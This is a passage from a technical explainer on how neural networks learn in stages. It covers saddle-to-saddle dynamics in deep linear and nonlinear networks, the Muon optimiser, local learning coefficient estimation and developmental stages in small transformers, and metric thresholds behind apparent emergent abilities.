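While s is tiny, c − s is almost equal to c, and s grows exponentially. Its relative growth rate, 2(c − s), is highest at the very start and only falls after that. The climb looks sudden because a tenfold increase from 0.0001 changes the output by less than 0.001, while a tenfold increase from 0.1 changes it by 0.9. From a starting output s₀, the run reaches half its target at

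t = ln(c/s₀ − 1) / (2c)

The climb from 10% to 90% of the target takes about 2.2/c, whatever the starting value s₀. A smaller s₀ only makes the climb start later.

### Two components, two steps

Now take two independent copies of the model, one with target 3 and the other with target 1, and add their losses. Both start with the same output. The times at which they reach half their targets are:

| Starting output | Target 3 | Target 1 | Gap |
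|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| 0.0001 | 1.72 | 4.61 | 2.89 |
| 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 | 4.42 |

Starting from 0.0001, the total loss falls from about 5 to just under 0.5 as the first copy reaches its target, stays there for a while, and then drops to zero. When the first copy is halfway to its target, the second output is only 0.003. In the behaviour space of the two outputs, the path runs from (0, 0) almost to (3, 0), then turns toward (3, 1). PCA on checkpoints from before the turn would find almost no variance in the second direction.

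The plateau between the two drops comes from another saddle. When the first copy has a = b = √3 and both weights of the second are zero, every gradient is zero and the loss is 0.5. In the one remaining escape direction, both weights of the second copy grow together. The run never reaches this saddle, but it gets within about 0.14 of it when the outputs start at 0.0001, and within 0.04 when they start at 0.000001. The smaller start takes the run closer, so it stays there longer. When the outputs start at 0.1, the two climbs overlap and there is no plateau.

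An observer who tracks the second output can predict the second step well before it happens. The output is 0.00027 at t = 0.5 and 0.00074 at t = 1, and extending that exponential growth gives a halfway time of 4.26. The true time is 4.61, because the growth slows near the target. In a large network, it is hard to know which of the many tiny components to measure.

A copy with a weaker target can get halfway to it first if it starts from a larger value. If the copy with target 3 starts at 0.000001 and the copy with target 1 starts at 0.01, the copy with target 1 gets halfway at time 2.30 and the other at 2.49. The order depends on both the initial weights and the growth rates, which the data determine.

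### Deep linear networks

The two copies are a special case of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices with nothing nonlinear in between. Such a network can only compute a linear function, but its training is nonlinear because the weights multiply one another. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved its training dynamics exactly in 2014 for favourable starting conditions. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) restates the result.

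It starts from the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the targets, with a strength λ. The result assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the layers are already lined up with these patterns, and that they have equal size along each of them. The modes then evolve independently. In a network with L layers, the amplitude θ of each mode obeys

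dθ/dt = L θ^(2−2/L) (λ − θ)

With two layers, this is the equation for s above, with λ as the target. The network therefore learns the strongest mode first, then the next, and the rank of the matrix it computes (the number of modes with non-zero amplitude) goes up one step at a time.

Real runs start from unaligned random weights, but *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that small random weights in two-layer networks become aligned during training. Suppose the weights start at size ε and the two largest strengths are s₁ and s₂. When the weights along the strongest mode reach a size of about 1, those along all the others are still only about ε^(1−s₂/s₁). In the example with targets 3 and 1, ε is 0.01 and the formula gives 0.01^(2/3), or about 0.05. If the two strengths are nearly equal, the exponent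 is close to zero and both modes grow together.

### Wide networks that act like narrow ones

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear networks. They treat a layer as a sum of units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head. They explain why saddles exist, what connects them, and why training follows those connections.

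When a network with one neuron reaches its best fit, its gradient is zero. If that neuron is split in two, with both halves keeping the same incoming weights and sharing the outgoing weight, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. Adding a neuron whose weights are all zero often works too. A narrow network's best solution is therefore also a zero-gradient point of every wider network, usually a saddle, because the extra neuron offers some way to lower the loss. Zhang and colleagues credit Fukumizu and Amari with discovering this hierarchy in 2000. In some nonlinear networks, these points can instead be local minima, where training could get stuck.

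The connections come from constraints that gradient flow preserves. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. If a neuron with zero weights outputs zero, it receives no gradient and its weights stay at zero. In a ReLU network, neurons whose weights are positive multiples of each other also stay in proportion. Points that satisfy such constraints form an invariant set, meaning that gradient flow starting in the set stays there. On this set the network acts like a narrower one, with each constraint reducing its effective width by one. In the two-copy example, setting both weights of the second copy to zero gives a set on which only the first copy can learn.

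When a network leaves a saddle by breaking exactly one constraint, it moves onto the set with one more effective unit. It then settles at the best fit available there, which is the next saddle unless the fit is already good enough. Zhang and colleagues call this repeated process saddle-to-saddle dynamics. These dynamics give a definite meaning to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complex ones. Each step adds one or a few effective units. A linear network gains rank, a convolutional network gains kernels, and an attention layer gains heads. A ReLU network gains kinks, the points where the straight pieces of its output meet and the slope changes.

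A real run starts from random weights that satisfy no constraint exactly, so some process has to bring them close to these sets. In layers that are linear in each unit's incoming weights, such as those of a linear network, this happens when the units line up as described above. All the units grow at once in the same direction, so together they act like a single unit.

In layers where the weights enter quadratically, one unit outgrows the rest. The simplest example is dv/dt = v², in which each unit's relative growth rate is proportional to its size. If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the second is still at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1, so a lead of 11% has become more than a hundredfold. Under exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the lead would still be 11%. Linear attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax, behaves like the quadratic case. One head activates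 while the others remain near zero, and then the process repeats among the rest.

Zhang and colleagues derived these dynamics only for two-layer linear and quadratic networks, using heuristic arguments for the later steps. They also simulated ReLU networks, convolutional networks and several deep networks, and many of these showed the same steps. Some networks behave differently, including those with tanh neurons. A tanh neuron is nearly linear while its weights are tiny, so the neurons first align as they would in a linear network. But proportional tanh neurons don't stay proportional once the weights grow, so nothing steers training toward the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks generally don't show saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

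### Telling data from initial weights

The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the data, so Zhang and colleagues tested them by training a linear network and a linear-attention model on tasks with three components and varying how unequal the components were in strength. Making all three equally strong removed every plateau in the linear network except the first, because the three modes left the origin together. The attention model kept its plateaus, though they were shorter, because its heads still started from random weights that differed enough to separate the heads.

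Adding neurons to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve, but adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus. With more randomly initialized heads, the largest starting values lie closer together, so the leading head has less of an advantage. This suggests one reason more heads might speed up training, at least in this simplified model.

Larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus in both models. With intermediate weights, the loss curve looked smoother, but the networks still learned roughly simple solutions first. With large weights, the steps in the loss curve generally disappear because training starts far from any set on which the network acts like a narrow one. Very large weights lead towards lazy training.

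The loss can still fall in steps when the initial weights are large. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation, which put it far from any saddle but close to an invariant set. The loss fell quickly at first, then went through plateaus and drops. When the starting rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell exponentially with no steps. The network still learned a low-rank solution, so a smooth exponential loss curve doesn't prove that training is lazy.

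### Leaving the first saddle of a deep network

Escape is exponential only when the output is a product of two weights. With three weights and output abc, the Hessian of the loss is zero at the origin, so it gives no escape direction. The run still escapes, but much more slowly at first.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long this takes in deep networks with smooth activations such as tanh or GELU. They start the first r layers at a small size ε and the rest at ordinary size. A single chain of weights shows the pattern. If the r small weights are equal, each grows roughly as dw/dt = w^(r−1), in units where the strength of the signal is 1. The times to reach 0.1 are:

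| Small layers, r | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

The time to leave the saddle depends on r, the number of layers whose initial weights are small, of order ε. It is constant for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) for r ≥ 3. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same scaling holds in full nonlinear networks. The total depth changes only the constant factor, so the time grows as log(1/ε) in a 20-layer network with two small layers, as it does in a two-layer network where both are small.

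Their proof relies on a quantity related to the conserved quantity a² − b². In a deep linear network under gradient flow, the difference between the summed squares of the weights in neighbouring layers stays constant. A smooth activation σ breaks this law by an amount that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a neuron's input. That expression is close to zero when z is small, so the law holds well enough throughout the first escape.

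The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and target. Rawal and DeWeese tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They set the unknown constant from one MNIST condition, used it to predict the escape times for other targets, other starting sizes and CIFAR-10, and report close agreement. The theory doesn't apply when the linear correlation is zero. This happens, for example, when the task is to decide whether two independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, have the same sign, because neither number alone helps predict the answer.

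For networks with a single output, Rawal and DeWeese find that several features of the target grow together as training leaves the first saddle, instead of one by one. This is consistent with the linear theory, because the correlation between many inputs and one output is a vector, which has only one singular value, so only one mode can grow. A sequence of steps requires several outputs or a later saddle, and their theory covers only the escape from the first saddle.

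ReLU networks need a different treatment because the loss has a kink at the origin. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) use the fact that doubling every weight in a network with L layers multiplies its output by 2^L. While the weights are tiny, their direction therefore changes much faster than their overall size. The direction settles first, at a point where the gradient is parallel to the weights, and the weights then grow in that direction.

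Bantzis and colleagues prove that along the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least as fast as ℓ^(1/4). This guaranteed factor grows slowly, only doubling from layer 1 to layer 16. The first few layers can have higher rank, and Bantzis and colleagues construct a small dataset for which the first layer has rank two. They conjecture that later saddles add rank in the narrowest part of the network. Their proofs cover only the first escape, and a given run may leave along a slower direction.

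### An optimiser that skips the saddles

All of this theory assumes gradient flow, and the choice of optimiser can change the outcome. Muon is a recent optimiser that works on whole weight matrices. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 trained it with Muon. At each step, Muon averages the gradient matrix with earlier ones, keeps the singular vectors of the result, and sets all its non-zero singular values to about 1. A weak mode therefore gets as large an update as a strong one.

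In the two-copy example, without momentum or noise, the weights of both copies then grow at constant speed, a = 0.01 + t. Both outputs follow (0.01 + t)² until the copy with target 1 finishes at t = 0.99. The copy with target 3 finishes at t = 1.72. The units of time aren't comparable with those of gradient flow. There is no plateau, and the weaker component finishes first. Dragutinović and colleagues report the same for deep linear networks. They also prove that in linear attention, under similar assumptions, this simplified Muon learns all the heads at once.

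They then looked for consequences in small experiments. In one, a linear network had to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. Ordinary minibatch gradient descent found the shared rule and got the unseen pairings right. Simplified Muon fitted the training pairings just as well but failed on the others. In another, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The version trained with gradient descent did almost as well on steps of −2, which it had not seen, as on steps of 2, while the Muon version did poorly on steps of −2.

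Learning the strongest feature first isn't always an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues added to images of handwritten digits a pixel whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did and reached higher accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, Muon did better.

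Jacobs and Burkholz (October 2026) argue that the loss of sequence is specific to full-batch training. Suppose the gradient along one mode is 0.1 and minibatch noise adds an error with standard deviation 1. The noisy gradient is positive 54% of the time, so if Muon keeps only its sign, the average step is 0.08. With a gradient of 0.3, the average step is 0.24. When noise is large compared with the gradient, the average step is again roughly proportional to the gradient, so strong modes grow faster than weak ones.

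The recovery is only partial in their equations. For two layers, they obtain dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ) after rescaling time, whereas gradient flow gives θ(λ − θ). With very small starting amplitudes, θ reaches λ/2 at time 1.02 for λ = 3 and 1.76 for λ = 1, and even smaller starting amplitudes barely change these times. Strong modes still come first, but there is no long plateau. Adding layers brings the equation closer to that of gradient flow. In their simulations of matrix reconstruction, small batches produced much clearer steps than the two-layer equation predicts, possibly because real minibatch noise, unlike the noise in their model, is concentrated in a few directions.

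This does not fit easily with the earlier experiments. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained with minibatches in the digit and format tasks, but the bias towards simple solutions was still missing. The minibatch noise may have been too weak compared with the gradients, though this is a guess. One could test it by repeating the format task with Muon at several batch sizes and checking whether performance on the unseen pairings improves as the batches shrink.

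### How far this reaches into language models

The evidence for saddle-to-saddle learning in large language models is limited. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a Llama-type model with 162 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens, using the Muon optimizer with three batch sizes. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix uses, and summed it over the model. At a fixed learning rate, quadrupling the batch size raised the total by 0.6%, from 42,928 to 43,182. When they raised the learning rate along with the batch size, the total rose by 0.3%. Both changes are in the predicted direction and larger than the reported uncertainty, but they are small. They also describe the finished models, so they don't show whether features appeared one at a time.

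Vision models provide somewhat more support. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier work that found stepwise loss curves in convolutional networks and vision transformers when researchers varied the size of the initial weights or a related scale. Zhang and colleagues also mention that large transformers can lose up to half of their deeper layers and still perform about as well after a little fine-tuning. They suggest that such networks might become more complex during training by using more layers. The layer-removal result is compatible with that idea, but it concerns trained models and has other possible explanations.

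One could test the theory directly by examining checkpoints on a plateau. If the theory holds, the gradient at those checkpoints should be close to zero, and a narrower network of the same design should be able to compute the same function. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test could serve as a general diagnostic only if their list of saddles is complete, which nobody has shown. In a language model, the total loss might not show a plateau in one component, because many other components would be growing at the same time.

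## Stages of training seen in the local shape of the loss

A language model's loss curve rarely plateaus, so it is a poor guide to where one phase of learning ends and the next begins. Researchers can instead examine the shape of the loss around each checkpoint and see whether it changes in stages. They track degeneracy, the extent to which the weights can change near a point without changing the loss.

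### Degeneracy and the volume of low-loss weights

Take two losses that each depend on two weights, x and y, and are lowest at the origin:

L₁ = x² + y⁴,  L₂ = x²

The weight y affects L₁ only slightly near the origin and doesn't affect L₂ at all. Both losses have the same Hessian at the origin, with curvature 2 along x and 0 along y, so we can't use it to tell a quartic valley from a flat one.

L₁ and L₂ can be distinguished by the volume of the region of nearby weights where the loss is within ε of its minimum. The condition x² ≤ ε leaves an interval of length 2√ε, while y⁴ ≤ ε leaves one of length 2ε^(1/4). If ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10, while the interval along a flat direction doesn't shrink. The area of the low-loss region near the origin is therefore proportional to ε^(3/4) for L₁ and ε^(1/2) for L₂.

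That exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. In general, the volume for small ε is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is 1 in both examples. When the directions are independent, as they are here, each quadratic direction adds ½ to λ, each quartic direction adds ¼ and each unused direction adds nothing. A model with d weights that the data pin down completely has λ = d/2, so one can read 2λ as an effective number of weights.

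In the two-weight model with output ab, the LLC (λ) is ½ everywhere on the valley floor even though the sharpness varies along it, so the LLC does not measure sharpness.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Edmund Lau and colleagues devised an estimator that lets the weights wander near a checkpoint w* and records how much the loss rises. It draws weights from the distribution

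p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where nβ sets how strongly the samples favour low loss and γ keeps them near the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

A single direction with L = ½Sx² shows why this works. Without γ, x has variance 1/(nβS), so the loss rises on average by 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½, whatever the curvature S. The same calculation with L = x⁴ gives ¼. With γ included, the quadratic direction contributes ½ · nβS/(nβS + γ), so directions with curvature far below γ/(nβ) contribute very little.

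The samples usually come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is minibatch gradient descent with added noise. Each chain of samples starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

w ← w − (h/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance h

where h is the step size. Each step computes the gradient on a new minibatch and records the loss. At the end, one averages the recorded losses over all steps and chains, subtracts the checkpoint's own loss and multiplies by nβ.

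Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this procedure throughout the training of two small transformers. For the language model they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with 100 texts per minibatch and nβ = 100/log 100, or about 21.7. An average rise in loss of 1 therefore gives an estimate of 21.7. Covering all the checkpoints took about 200 hours on one A100 processor. Reusing the same random noise at every checkpoint made the curve smoother.

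### A theorem about Bayesian learners

The interest in λ comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The theory concerns Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. After n data points, the probability it gives to a region of parameter space depends on the region's free energy,

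F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

where the integral runs over the region and φ is the probability density before any data. Lower free energy means higher probability. Under certain technical conditions, Watanabe's formula gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the loss at the region's best point. The terms left out grow more slowly, at a rate of log log n or less.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. With 10,000 data points, their free energies are about 1,092 and 1,361, so the simpler first region is more probable. With 100,000, they are about 10,115 and 9,576, so the more accurate second region is more probable. The switch comes at about n = 42,600, where the reduction in the loss term, 0.01n, overtakes the extra complexity penalty, 40 log n. The odds change abruptly, from 100 to 1 for the first region to 100 to 1 against it within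 about 1,000 data points, even though the data arrive at a steady rate.

This is a theorem about Bayesian inference and only an analogy for gradient descent. In the formula, n is the number of data points, not training steps. A probability distribution can also shift to a distant region without passing through the points in between, which a training run cannot do. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study of small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input). In it, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues saw rapid switches between ways of encoding the input under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, and the estimated LLC jumped at these switches. It is not known how the two processes are related in general.

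### Stages in two small transformers

By this analogy, a model might settle briefly between transitions, so Hoogland and colleagues looked for plateaus in the LLC curve. They smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or reached a minimum close to zero. These boundaries divide training into developmental stages.

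Their language model had about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads. They found five stages and then measured what the model had learned in each:

| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
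| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer induction heads form, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads in the third and fourth stages form an induction circuit. The first-layer heads record which token came before each position. The second-layer heads use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. For instance, the model became much better at completing the name "Dursley" after it had appeared once.

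The other transformer had about 50,000 weights. Its input was a list of number pairs (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule, and it had to predict y for a new x. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict zero, the best prediction that ignores the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to infer the rule from the examples. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it got worse at this for unusually large inputs, and many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero. The LLC fell sharply over the same period. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the vanishing weights explain part of the fall, because they make the output insensitive to many other weights. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

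All five seeds of the regression model went through the same five stages. All five seeds of the language model went through the first four, though in three of them the last one split in two. For the regression model, the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues did not show three of the four boundaries between stages.

The falls in the LLC don't fit the theories that motivated the search. In the usual account of saddle escape, a network adds complexity step by step, and in the free-energy example λ rises. Lowering λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem. The word "drives" in their title goes further than their evidence, which shows only that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in the model. They leave the causal question to future work.

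### Structure that appears and then fades

The LLC describes the surroundings of a point in parameter space, but the same group also looked for stages in behaviour space. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the first version of the paper, describes a method called essential dynamics, which applies PCA to a transformer's path through behaviour space and looks for sharp turns. A random walk also produces turns, in the form of Lissajous curves, so the method counts a turn only if it occurs at the same time and place in several projections. Two turns in the language model passed this test, one corresponding to learning that a space should follow a completed word and the other to learning the induction pattern. The revised paper uses only the LLC to set its stage boundaries.

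In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to many runs at once. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on the same kind of regression problem, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed set of M. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one run used a new rule every time. Such a model can do well by memorising the M rules and working out which of them fit the examples, or by using ridge regression, a form of least-squares fitting that also works for rules it has never seen. For any finite M, memorising gives the lower loss on the training rules.

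All the runs had one rule in common, so Carroll and colleagues used it to generate 512 probe sequences. Each checkpoint makes 16 predictions per sequence, so its behaviour is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. They stacked the predictions of all checkpoints from every run in one matrix, applied PCA, and then projected the two ideal strategies into the same plane.

With few rules, the paths went straight to memorisation. With 16 to 128 rules, they bent towards ridge regression and then turned to memorisation. The error on unseen rules fell and then rose, so the models had gained a general ability and lost it. Researchers call a solution that forms and later disappears "transient structure". With 362 or more rules, the models reached ridge regression and stayed there.

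The two components in this plot account for only 27.5% of the variance, so most of the movement lies outside it. But the second component is more than an artefact of smooth paths, because it lines up with the difference between the two strategies, which Carroll and colleagues had not included in the PCA, and it also tracks the error on unseen rules.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the free-energy formula. As M grows, memorising takes a more complex solution and its advantage in loss shrinks. At intermediate M, memorising has lower loss but higher λ, so a Bayesian learner would start with ridge regression and switch to memorising later. The LLC estimates for the trained models partly fit this explanation. They rise with M and pass the value for ridge regression at about the point where the detours begin, but they level off above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues did not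 expect.

The formula also implies that a Bayesian learner with enough data would always end up memorising, but the transformers with many rules never did. They may have been too small or trained too briefly, or gradient descent may follow a different principle, and the experiments don't show which.

### Susceptibilities

One LLC for a whole model can show that something changed, but it doesn't identify which part of the model changed or which data it concerns. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a finer measurement, the susceptibility. It uses the same kind of sampling around a checkpoint. For one component, such as an attention head, and one token in its context, it is

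χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here φ is a quantity that depends on the component, ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. Adding a small multiple δ of ℓ − L to the loss gives the token slightly more weight in the data and, to first order, changes the average of φ by nβδχ. The susceptibility therefore estimates how the component would respond to a change in the data, without retraining.

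In a transformer with 3 million weights, these responses separated the induction heads from heads that handle common token sequences. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by their responses across the 16 heads of such a model, so tokens the model handles similarly lie close together.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million weights. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 interpretable clusters, including words that open a sentence, exponents in formulas and brackets in multiple-choice answers. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a Pythia model with 70 million weights. The clusters also persisted in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

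Their explanation resembles the theory of deep linear networks. They treat the probabilities of each next token in each context as a matrix and split it into modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons load on the same modes, so they should produce similar responses once the model has learned those modes. The true probabilities of real text are unknown, so nobody can compute its modes, and this remains a hypothesis about why the clusters form.

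*Patterning* (2026) reports that reweighting training examples along the second principal component of the susceptibilities made the induction circuit form earlier or later in a small language model. This intervention is stronger evidence than a match in timing, because the susceptibilities were used to choose how to reweight the data. The experiment reweighted the data only once, at the start of training, and the reasoning behind it depends on the assumption that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour.

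### What the sampler measures

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum, and most checkpoints aren't at one. On a plain slope, L = −gx, the estimator returns −(nβg)²/γ, a negative number that depends on the slope and the estimator's settings, not degeneracy. A larger γ pushes this number towards zero but also hides the shallow directions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning, interprets its output as a true LLC only near a local minimum.

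The post on the first version of the transformer study calls using the estimator throughout training a "slight sleight of hand". Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates once γ was large enough, but they have no theory of why. They suggest, as one possibility, that each checkpoint is a critical point of a function other than the loss.

Poor sampler settings also distort the estimates. If the step size is too small, the chains don't settle, and if γ is too small, they escape to regions with lower loss. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that plain SGLD with too large a step can return plausible but wrong values. A version that rescales the step for each weight gave steadier curves and failed visibly when the step was too large. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this version for transformers. The boundaries between stages also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the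 amount of smoothing and the threshold for a plateau.

Most of the evidence on stages comes from models with at most a few million weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) note in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that researchers have since applied the LLC and susceptibilities to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model of 9 billion, but without an independently identified mechanism to compare them with. They identified one in Pythia-1B by disabling parts of the model, and found 26 heads and other components that help it match closing brackets to opening ones. They then measured the loss around all 144 of the model's components at 154 checkpoints. Their loss was the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum.

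Standard SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so its samples don't describe the immediate surroundings of the checkpoint. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples in a region where predictions barely changed, the loss there was almost exactly quadratic. In the components they checked, the quartic correction was typically about 0.03% of the estimate.

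This weakens the argument that started with the quartic valley. Inside that region, the estimate is essentially a count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, and a full list of the Hessian's eigenvalues gives the same count. Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC only with the largest eigenvalue and the sum, both of which depend mostly on the steepest directions. There is also no natural threshold at which to stop counting. When Ji and colleagues made the threshold a hundred times lower, the count grew about sixteenfold, so it depends on the sampler's settings as well as the model.

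The LLC estimate only partly matched the bracket mechanism. At the end of training, it ranked the components in much the same order as the effect of disabling them, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 on ordinary text containing brackets. During training, the estimate followed changes in a component's effect reasonably well outside the bracket circuit (0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). Once a circuit component has formed, it grows stronger along directions that the estimate already includes.

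The standard sampler may still measure something useful, since its wide-ranging estimates followed the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket (0.46), and none of the local measurements did. These results come from one model and one artificial task.

In their review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective". Researchers detect a transition after training and match it to an event they already know about, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict one. One possible early sign in the small language model was that the heads of the future induction circuit began to exchange information in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. But Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine only because they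 had seen the finished circuit. Their smoothing also used checkpoints from both sides of each boundary, and a forecast would have only the earlier ones.

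## Sudden gains, averages and chance between runs

A score can jump between two checkpoints even though the model moved no faster than usual. The score is a function of the model's position in behaviour space, and it may be flat across most of that space and steep in one small part. A smooth score can mislead too, because it may average over many sharp changes. Four situations are easy to confuse:

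| Situation | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The metric has a threshold | Score the same checkpoints with a continuous measure | The jump disappears |
| An average hides real transitions | Plot separate curves for groups of examples | Sharp changes appear at different times |
| Slow motion ends in a sudden change of behaviour | Follow the weights and the test loss after the training loss flattens | Steady movement precedes the jump |
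| Some runs succeed and others fail | Train with many seeds | The scores form two clusters |

The debate over sudden gains began with comparisons between models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The same four explanations apply whether the comparison is between models of different sizes or between checkpoints of one run.

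### Thresholds in the metric

Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match metric gives credit only when all ten digits are right, so the average score is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | Exact match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

As the accuracy per digit, p, rises from 50% to 80%, the exact-match score for a ten-digit answer gains 11 points, and it gains another 80 as p rises from 80% to 99%. The log-probability of the whole answer, 10 log p, increases by 4.7 over the first range and 2.1 over the second, so most of the improvement on that measure comes before the apparent jump in exact match.

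In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that effects like this explain reported emergent abilities. According to Quanta Magazine, they used new metrics for addition problems and found that larger models got more of the digits right, with no sudden jump.

The choice of metric explains some sudden gains but not all. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a study by Du and others in which some abilities appeared only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain value, whether or not the metric was continuous. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends varying the prompts as well as the metric, and removing any worked examples from the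 prompts, because some apparent abilities depend on those examples.

The choice of threshold also affects when a skill seems to appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which nine models acquired a set of skills. When a skill counted as acquired at a score of 0.5, the correlation between orders averaged 0.86 across pairs of models. When the threshold was half of each model's own best score, the average was 0.53, and one pair had a correlation of only 0.085.

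### Transitions hidden in an average

A model could learn 100 skills one after another over 10,000 steps, with the loss on each skill falling from 1 to 0 within 100 steps and staying there. The average loss would fall in a straight line, even though the model learned every skill abruptly.

Sorting the examples by type is sometimes enough to reveal differences in timing that an average hides. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks how a model learns grammar, using pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other is not. The training loss fell smoothly, but the model improved on different grammatical rules at different checkpoints. The log-likelihood of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement was not just an effect of scoring each pair as right or wrong.

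A single example can depend on several skills, however, and then its own loss curve is an average too. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split the loss by direction in parameter space as well as by example. For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss over one interval is roughly

(b · ∇L(x; θₜ)) × (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ))

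The first factor is how fast the loss on x changes along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. Adding up these contributions over training gives a loss curve for each example and direction. The full method, POLCA, also corrects for curvature, then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions by taking the Hessian's top eigenvector at 50 points in training, each time at right angles to the directions already chosen. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over the run, because these were likely to reflect oscillation.

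They tested the method on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, since the model learned them at different times. It did not separate the sums that required carrying a 1:

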